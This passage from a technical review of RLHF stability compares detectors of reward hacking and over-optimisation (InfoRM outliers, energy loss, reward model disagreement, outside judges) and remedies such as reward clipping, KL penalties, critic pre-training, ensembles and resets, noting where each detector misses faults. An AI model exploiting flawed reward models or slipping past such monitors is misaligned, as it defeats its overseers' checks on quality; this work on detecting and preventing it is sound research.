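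A policy identical to the starting model would then have about 1% of its responses flagged. In a batch of 128, five or more flags would occur by chance about once in 100 batches, or roughly ten times in a run of 1,000 iterations. Engineers should therefore wait for several high batches in a row. They should also check the 1% rate on held-out responses from the starting model, because that figure assumes a normal distribution.

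Miao and colleagues found the outlier pattern with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15 datasets, which is broad support. But the outliers appeared only in InfoRM's compressed space, not in ordinary reward models, so a team has to train an additional model to use the method. GPT-4 labelled responses using a list of known bad habits, so it is unclear whether the detector would catch a new one. The detector might also flag unusually good answers, since an outlier is just an unusual response.

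### Energy loss in the policy

A detector based on the policy's own activations would not need the additional reward model. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add up the absolute values of the numbers entering the policy's last layer and subtract the same sum for the numbers leaving it. They call this difference energy loss and average it over the tokens of a response.

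Energy loss rose gradually during PPO in all the models tested, and it rose most in responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking. People agreed with more than 95% of GPT-4's labels. Average energy loss also rises in ordinary training, so an engineer monitoring a run needs a threshold for an excessive rise, which probably depends on the model.

The theoretical support is weaker than the measurements. The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on how much information a response carries about its prompt. Apart from constants, the bound is the average of $(\Delta E + \alpha)^2$, where $\Delta E$ is the energy loss. The offset $\alpha$ is the average size of the layer's output minus that of its input, which is the negative of the average energy loss, so the expression is the variance of the energy loss. If energy loss rises by the same amount for every prompt, and $\alpha$ changes with it,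 the bound stays the same. A second theorem uses the size of the layer's output instead, which did shrink in training, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that responses became less relevant.

The researchers also measured relevance directly, as the difference between a response's perplexity with and without its context. Relevance fell when energy loss became excessive. This measure could also be used to detect pattern collapse, because if removing the question hardly changes how predictable the answer is, the answer probably has little to do with the question.

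### Other reward models and outside judges

Disagreement between several reward models can also help detect over-optimisation. Engineers train the models on the same comparisons, rescale their scores using the starting model's responses, and track how much they disagree about the policy's current responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of the policy's responses agreed less and less as PPO went on. This check can miss errors that the reward models share. If they all give higher scores to long answers, they will agree while the policy exploits that bias.

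The most direct check is to have a model that played no part in training score the policy at regular intervals. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare successive checkpoints with the starting model, judging each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting each tie as half a win. The win rate of plain PPO fell significantly late in training, which is a much clearer sign of over-optimisation than any internal signal. PPO with a length penalty was more stable but also declined in the end, because length doesn't capture faults such as excessive caution, which an alarm based on length would also miss.

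This check can need hundreds of comparisons per checkpoint. If the true win rate falls from 60% to 50%, 100 comparisons per checkpoint give a difference with a standard error of 7 points, so the fall could easily be mistaken for noise. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 3.5 points and the fall is clear. Win rates judged by GPT-4 also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions, as Miao and colleagues note, so the instructions should stay the same throughout a run.

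The table gives each detector's likely behaviour on Zheng and colleagues' vanilla PPO run, inferred from how the detector works.

| Detector | Likely behaviour as the policy fell into fixed patterns | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers in InfoRM | Would probably rise, since repetition was among the faults that produced outliers | Faults in features that the compression discards |
| Energy loss | Would rise, but perhaps no more clearly than in a good run | Any fault, if the threshold comes from a different model |
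| Disagreement among reward models | Uncertain, because models trained on the same comparisons might all favour length | Errors that all the reward models share |
| Outside judge | Would show no gain in quality, as GPT-4 did in the actual run | Faults that the judge also likes, and anything between two checks |

An outside judge is the only one of the four that measures quality, so its scores should determine whether to stop a run. The others are easier to compute often and can show when an extra judgement is worthwhile. In the run where the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, judging a checkpoint every 500 steps would not have revealed a problem until step 1,000. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index also lags and requires the policy to answer a set of test prompts.

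### Do averages warn early enough?

Most curves in a training log are batch averages, which can hide a growing problem in a small part of the batch. Microsoft's engineering post *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this in agents that call software tools. It tracks the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio between the policy's probability of a token and a reference policy's, separately for text before and after a tool call.

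This percentile stayed level or fell before tool calls but grew steadily after them, without a spike in the average loss, reward or entropy. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports the post's explanation that tool output leads the policy into situations the reference policy rarely handled.

An average can hide such growth. Suppose log-ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to a KL of about 0.005 nats per token. Suppose the standard deviation then grows to 0.5 in 1% of tokens.

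| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL per token | 0.0050 | 0.0062 |
| 95th percentile, all tokens | 0.196 | 0.202 |
| 95th percentile, affected tokens only | 0.196 | 0.98 |

The average KL rises by 24%, which could easily be mistaken for normal drift, and the percentile over all tokens is even less sensitive. Only the separate percentile shows the fivefold change, so splitting the data matters more here than replacing the average with a percentile.

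The post's evidence is limited, since Microsoft describes the reproduction as small and short and does not claim that the effect is the same size in every setting. The averages stayed stable while the tail grew, so these runs don't establish how long before a failure the tail starts to grow, or how often it grows without a failure following. Microsoft also argues that the tail makes gradients noisier, but the gradient in PPO depends on the ratio between the current policy's token probabilities and those of the policy that sampled the tokens. If the reference policy is instead the frozen starting model, a growing tail shows that the policy has drifted from that model, but not necessarily that its updates are noisier.

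Classic RLHF has no tool calls, but engineers could split its logs by prompt type, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or by position in the response. In Zheng and colleagues' run, average KL, length and perplexity all changed, but only after the reward had diverged from human judgement, so these averages could show a problem already under way. No experiment described here measures how much earlier a tail statistic or an internal signal would have appeared in the same run.

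### Collapse under a stable KL

The problem is hardest to notice when the KL doesn't move. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, argues that a policy can lose diversity while the reward improves, the KL levels off and each individual response still looks good. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it in a training run. The closest measurement it cites is from another study, in which deployed agents' accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of their output fell 6.5-fold. That shows accuracy can hide a loss of diversity, but it isn't evidence about KL during PPO.

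Gao and colleagues give a formula that predicts the gold score from the KL, but the KL doesn't show where that score peaks for a new reward model. Bajaj also cites them to claim that the reward and KL curves give no signal of reward hacking, which goes too far.

A policy can collapse while its KL stays stable, and a simple calculation supports this better than the paper's evidence does. Suppose a policy answers a prompt with any of 100 responses, equally often, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.01%. Each response is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, so the KL is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. If the policy later collapses to a single response that the reference model gives 1% of the time, the KL is again 4.6 nats.

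The policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are, falls from 4.6 nats to zero in this example, so an entropy curve would reveal the change. But if the policy already gave one fixed response to each prompt and then began giving the same response to all of them, the curve would not show it. Detecting that requires comparing responses to different prompts, or testing whether removing the prompt changes how predictable the response is.

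## What prevents spikes, and at what cost?

A remedy can lower the KL without improving the responses, or improve the responses while the KL rises. The table therefore lists the effects on KL and response quality separately, and orders the main remedies by the part of training they act on.

| Remedy | Acts on | Effect on KL or stability | Effect on independent quality | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
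| Normalising and clipping rewards | Advantages | Delays collapse | Unclear | A threshold to tune |
| Larger KL penalty | Drift of the policy | Lowers the KL | Helps up to a point, then limits learning | Smaller reward gains |
| Pre-training the critic | Value estimates | Steadier start | Large gain on long mathematical answers | Extra training before PPO |
| Reward model ensemble | Score | Little direct limit on the KL | Higher gold scores | Several reward models |
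| Early stopping | Length of training | Caps the KL | Depends on where the run stops | Training may stop too soon |
| Sentence-level credit | Advantages | Steadier objective, higher late KL | Judges preferred the responses | About 80% more time per step |

Other remedies work before or during the update. TensorFlow's version of Adam shrinks the first steps, and divergence limits restrict later steps. Correcting the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer removes errors from the probability ratios. The adaptive KL controller reacts too slowly to stop a sudden jump in KL.

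### Rewards and advantages

Extreme scores can dominate a batch, so many programs change the rewards before PPO uses them. Zheng and colleagues tested several such changes on their 7-billion-parameter dialogue model. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation did little. This is unsurprising, because dividing all the rewards by the same number leaves their relative sizes unchanged, and Adam largely cancels the effect on gradient size.

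Normalisation with clipping had a clearer effect. It replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\text{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big),$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. One of the thresholds they tried was $\delta = 0.3$. If scores follow a normal distribution, 76% of them lie outside that range, so for most responses the reward shows only whether the score was above or below average. A response that exploits the reward model and scores five standard deviations above the mean earns no more than one that scores 0.3 above it.

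The KL kept rising in that run, so clipping probably only delays collapse. One possible reason is that the average moves with the policy. Once most responses contain a mild exploit, a response with a stronger one is again above average and earns the full 0.3. Clipping limits how much an exploit can gain in one batch but doesn't remove the incentive to exploit.

Looser clipping thresholds let the policy change more and reach higher rewards late in training, though Zheng and colleagues warn that higher rewards did not mean better answers. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect but was harder to tune. Adding more clipping is not necessarily safer, because changes to the advantages and to the critic's loss interfered with each other. Zheng and colleagues recommend clipping the rewards loosely and constraining the policy.

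### How large should the KL penalty be?

Zheng and colleagues found that training remained stable for much longer with a KL penalty on each token, using a coefficient of 0.05, than with reward clipping alone. They also report that RLHF could improve responses noticeably while the KL from the starting model stayed close to zero. Anthropic had used a coefficient of 0.001 for its 2022 assistant and found that the penalty had no significant effect.

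Zheng and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the size of the coefficient could account for much of it. Suppose the score rises with the square root of the KL, as it did approximately in Anthropic's runs. For a KL of $K$ nats, the penalised reward is then

$$c\sqrt K - \beta K,$$

where $c$ measures how quickly the score rises. It peaks at $K = c^2/4\beta^2$, so making $\beta$ 50 times smaller moves the peak 2,500 times further out. If a coefficient of 0.05 held a policy at 10 nats, 0.001 would in principle let it drift to 25,000 nats. The square-root relation would fail long before that, but so weak a penalty would hardly affect a run of ordinary length.

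The effect of the KL coefficient also depends on the scale of the reward. If clipping confines rewards to between −0.3 and 0.3, one response can score at most 0.6 points more than another. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for 12 nats of drift cancels that advantage, while at $\beta = 0.001$ it takes 600 nats. A coefficient copied from another project can therefore make the penalty much stronger or weaker than intended if the spread of scores is different.

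When Zheng and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient, weaker penalties produced higher rewards but more drift. Training fluctuated somewhat early on at every setting, so the penalty improved long-term stability more than early stability.

They tried other constraints on the policy too:

- Changing PPO's clipping range made little difference and did not provide the lasting stability of the KL penalty.
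- Clipping the overall size of the gradient made no clear difference.
- An entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, worked only with careful tuning. A 10% change in its threshold made training fail.
- Using the reference model as the old policy in PPO's ratios, together with the KL penalty, removed the early fluctuations but reduced final performance.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger KL penalty slowed the policy's drift but did not change the gold score at a given KL, so a lower KL is not evidence of better answers at that KL. The penalty may still improve the final model by keeping the policy from drifting past the point where quality peaks.

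### What PPO-max combines

Zheng and colleagues combined the settings they found most useful in a recipe called PPO-max:

- It normalises and clips rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, then adds the KL penalty.
- The critic starts from the reward model and trains on its own before PPO begins.
- The program clips the gradient and the critic's loss, and keeps only a small store of sampled responses so that the data stay close to the current policy.
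- The policy also continues to train on ordinary pretraining text, which helps it retain its general abilities.

PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 training steps. This shows that its combination of techniques can work at 7 billion parameters, but not how much each technique contributes. For example, PPO-max includes gradient clipping, which had no clear effect when tested alone.

The evidence on quality comes from comparisons with the SFT model. On English harmlessness prompts, annotators preferred the PPO-max model in 62% of cases and the SFT model in 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%. These results show that PPO-max improved on its starting point, but not that it beats plain PPO stopped at its best checkpoint, which would be the more relevant comparison for judging the stability measures.

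PPO also lowered the Chinese model's scores on C-Eval, a broad set of multiple-choice exams. Training on pretraining text reduced this decline but required extra computation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they prioritized stability over the best final performance.

### Preparing the critic

In their 2024 study, Huang and colleagues initialized the critic from the reward model, as many RLHF programs do. Both networks take a response and output a number, but the reward model is trained to score finished responses, whereas the critic has to predict the final reward from an unfinished one.

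Zheng and colleagues found that this mismatch had little lasting effect. A critic initialised from the SFT model, with a random output layer, gave similar results to one initialised from the reward model. However, training the critic before updating the policy made optimisation more stable, so they recommend it as a replacement for learning-rate warm-up.

How the critic was initialized mattered far more for long answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason at length about competition mathematics. When they initialized the critic from a reward model, responses quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell.

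Yuan and colleagues trace the collapse to the reward model's low scores for unfinished text. As a response nears completion, the critic's predictions rise, and PPO's advantage formula counts each rise as a success. If the prediction rises steadily from −1 to 0 over 100 tokens and $\lambda = 0.95$, these rises add 0.20 to the first token's advantage but only 0.01 to the last one's. PPO therefore favours early tokens over late ones, which they say teaches the policy to write shorter responses.

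To correct the starting point, they sampled responses from the fixed SFT policy and trained the critic on the rewards that followed, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Response length then stopped collapsing. After this pre-training, they kept $\lambda = 1$ for the critic and used a lower value for the policy. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of 0.6% for a token 100 places earlier, so the critic learns little about early tokens directly. In a 24-token continuation, the weight for the first token is still 31%.

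| Method, with a context of 8,000 tokens | Accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| Pre-trained critic, same $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 29.4% |
| Pre-trained critic, separate $\lambda$ (VC-PPO) | 41.9% |

The paper's introduction reports a larger improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, but that comparison appears to be between a run with an 8,000-token context and one with a 16,000-token context. Even the gain from 5.6% to 41.9% is very large, and it is in accuracy on exam questions with known answers, so it reflects better answers and not just smoother training.

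More critic pre-training did not always help. In another test, accuracy was 20.6% after 50 steps, 30.1% after 100 and 25.1% after 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic begins to overfit.

Response length probably explains much of the disagreement between the two teams, since errors accumulate over more tokens in a long answer. The reward also differed. Yuan and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a critic that started from a reward model had learned to predict a different quantity. Yuan and colleagues also did not use a KL penalty, which PPO-max used to slow the policy while the critic caught up.

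Critic pre-training should make the first advantage estimates more accurate, but it cannot prevent an oversized update later in the run from making the critic outdated again. Both teams gave the critic a learning rate two to three times the policy's, which may help it catch up. Neither study measures how this affects KL spikes.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

More accurate advantage estimates still push the policy in the wrong direction if the reward model's score is wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests whether using several reward models can protect against errors in any one of them. The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, typically five 44-million-parameter reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model to measure quality. In many of the experiments, a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate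 disagreement among human labellers.

The paper compares the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. This example uses a multiple of 0.5, the setting that worked best with best-of-n sampling.

| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Exploit of one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

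The average prefers the exploit because a single model overrates it. The other two methods prefer the sound answer.

With PPO and no KL penalty, these two cautious ensemble methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and that penalty lowered performance considerably. The ensemble gave a better gold score with a penalty 20 times smaller, which is good evidence that it does more than limit KL divergence. The main comparison used three PPO seeds.

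An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. The five reward models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, so they probably overrate many of the same responses. If all five give a bad answer a score of 7, each method in the table also gives it 7.

Running several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes using less by giving a single reward model three output layers. In results averaged over three seeds with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the gold score rose and then fell under ordinary PPO, and the three-output model counteracted this decline. But the three outputs share almost the whole network, so they probably share more errors than separate models would.

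Constrained optimisation, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed for RLHF in 2023, limits the score itself. It suits rewards with several components, each of which is a useful guide to quality only up to some value. The method gives each component a weight that falls when its score exceeds that value, so the policy is no longer rewarded for pushing the score higher. Finding the right values requires an independent measure of quality, which is the most demanding part of the method. The weights also adjust over many updates, so, like the adaptive KL controller, they may react too slowly to a sudden jump.

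### Stopping and resetting

Early stopping can apply to a single batch or to the whole run. Within a batch, the program checks the update KL after each pass and skips the remaining passes if it exceeds a limit. On the batch that Hugging Face recorded, a limit of 0.001 would have stopped training with PyTorch's Adam, where the update KL had reached 0.0024 after two of the four passes, but not with OpenAI's original version, where it was 0.00037. Because the check happens after the policy has changed, it prevents further steps but doesn't undo the one that crossed the limit. Undoing that step requires a copy of the earlier weights and of the optimiser's averages.

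Stopping the run when the reference KL reaches a set value limits total drift. If quality follows Gao and colleagues' formula and peaks at 10 nats, stopping anywhere between 5 and 17.5 nats keeps at least 95% of the maximum gain, so the limit need not be precise. But a weak reward model can move the peak far below 5 nats, so a KL limit is best used to pause training and let an independent judge compare the saved checkpoints.

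Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch et al., 2023) keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with that average, then resets the average to the starting model. Each reset pulls the policy back towards the starting model but keeps part of what it has learned, so training can continue.

This can be a good trade for small changes, where the KL grows with the square of the gain in score, so moving halfway back would remove three quarters of the KL but only half of the gain. After a large spike, this approximation may fail, and an average that includes weights from the spike may perform poorly. The critic would also need adjusting, since it has learned to predict returns for the policy before the reset.

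Resets don't correct the reward model. If an exploit still earns a high score, the policy can learn it again, so the quality of each new checkpoint needs checking.

### Replacing PPO's loss

PPO uses separate losses for the policy and the critic. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, replace them with a single one. Their method, KLQ, predicts the value of choosing token $a$ after text $s$ as

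$$Q(s,a) = \tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V(s),$$

where $\tau$ is the KL penalty coefficient and $V$ the critic's prediction. Training reduces the squared difference between $Q$ and an estimate of the return. If a token turns out better than predicted, the program can close the gap by making the token more probable, by raising $V$, or both.

KLQ has no clipped ratio. Brown and colleagues prove that an idealised version of it is equivalent to a form of PPO that penalises the update KL with a weight of

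$$\tau\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ controls how far each training target moves from the old prediction. All their experiments used $\alpha = 1$, which makes that weight zero. In practice, the learning rate and the small number of gradient steps must therefore keep each update small. At $\tau = 0.05$, correcting a one-point error through the policy alone would require the token's log-probability to rise by 20 nats.

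KLQ and PPO reached a similar balance of reward and KL across different penalty coefficients, in almost the same training time. The comparison covered Reddit summaries and dialogue, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and 75,000 responses per run. KLQ seemed slightly less sensitive to the learning rate, though the curves were noisy.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, KLQ had the higher win rate at every penalty coefficient tested. Each comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, which gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points for a win rate near 50%. The consistent result is encouraging, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. KLQ also did not lower the KL at a given reward, and Brown and colleagues repeated few runs, so the evidence does not yet justify recommending it as a remedy for spikes.

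### Giving credit to sentences

A reward model scores the whole response, so PPO has to estimate which parts deserve credit. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first divides the score among sentences, based on how much it changes when each sentence is replaced with variants. A small network then adjusts the credit of individual tokens within each sentence, and clipping limits the adjustment.

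Chen and colleagues tested the method on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They report these stability measures over three seeds:

| | Plain PPO | S2T-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in PPO's objective, steps 0–1,000 | 0.01134 ± 0.03368 | 0.00101 ± 0.01299 |
| Average change in PPO's objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | 0.01106 ± 0.02562 | 0.00719 ± 0.01361 |
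| Mean KL, steps 0–1,000 | 0.00405 ± 0.00248 | 0.00418 ± 0.00141 |
| Mean KL, steps 5,000–6,000 | 0.00523 ± 0.00139 | 0.00837 ± 0.00289 |

The objective fluctuated 91% less early in training but only 35% less towards the end. By then the KL was 60% higher than with plain PPO. The method therefore seems to smooth training without keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

The ± value for S2T-RLHF early in training, on the first measure, can't be the standard deviation of three seed averages. This measure averages absolute changes, so it can't be negative, and the standard deviation of three non-negative numbers is at most 1.73 times their mean. The reported value is almost 13 times the mean, so it must describe something else, perhaps variation between steps. Without the variation between seeds, the table can't show whether the improvement is reliable.

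The evidence on quality is more favourable to S2T-RLHF. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy, GPT-4o mini preferred S2T-RLHF to plain PPO in 58.1% of comparisons and plain PPO in 28.4%. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the figures were 56.8% and 29.8%. But each step took 21.2 seconds instead of 11.7, and most of the extra time went into scoring the altered sentences.

One further run shows that a remedy can itself cause spikes. Two other methods, ABC and SCAR, divide the score directly among tokens. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, about three times the usual setting, their KL rose while their reward fell below zero for much of training. ABC's KL began to spike sharply after about 450 steps. A rising KL with a falling reward suggests failed optimisation, which Chen and colleagues blame on noise in the token-level credit. S2T-RLHF avoided this failure. However, in related tests of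 the first 500 steps, plain PPO usually kept the KL as low as any method did, so dividing credit more finely seems to have caused part of the problem that S2T-RLHF solves.

### When is it safe to remove the KL penalty?

Yuan and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero because a rule that checks mathematical answers cannot be exploited the way a learned reward model can. An accurate checker judges an answer correctly however far the policy has moved from the reference model. The KL penalty is then no longer needed for one of its main purposes, keeping the policy near text that a learned reward model can score reliably.

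Removing the penalty also saves the memory and compute needed to store and run the reference model, and it lets the policy develop ways of reasoning that the reference model rarely uses. The second benefit is larger for long answers, because the KL adds up over tokens. With rewards of 1 and −1 and $\beta = 0.05$, 40 nats of drift cancel the 2-point advantage of a correct answer over an incorrect one. In an 8,000-token response, that is an average of only 0.005 nats per token.

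The argument depends on what the checker tests. A code checker with incomplete tests may accept a faulty solution, and a policy can learn to exploit this. A mathematics checker usually checks only the final answer, so its reward doesn't keep the reasoning readable or preserve the model's other skills. Yuan and colleagues also monitored their model on science questions and programming problems, which detects lost abilities more directly than limiting the KL does.

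With a learned reward model, the case for removing the KL penalty is much weaker. Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without one, and the gold scores eventually fell. Such a run can still produce a good model if it is checked often and an independent judge selects a checkpoint from before the decline. An ensemble of reward models makes a smaller penalty reasonable, but a coefficient of 0.01 still worked better than none.

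Without the KL penalty, engineers still need to limit each update, because noisy gradients and sampler mismatch can destabilise training even when every reward is correct. They can also keep the reference model to measure KL divergence occasionally, without using it in the reward. If a run mixes mathematics with open-ended conversation, they could apply the penalty only to the responses that a learned reward model scores.
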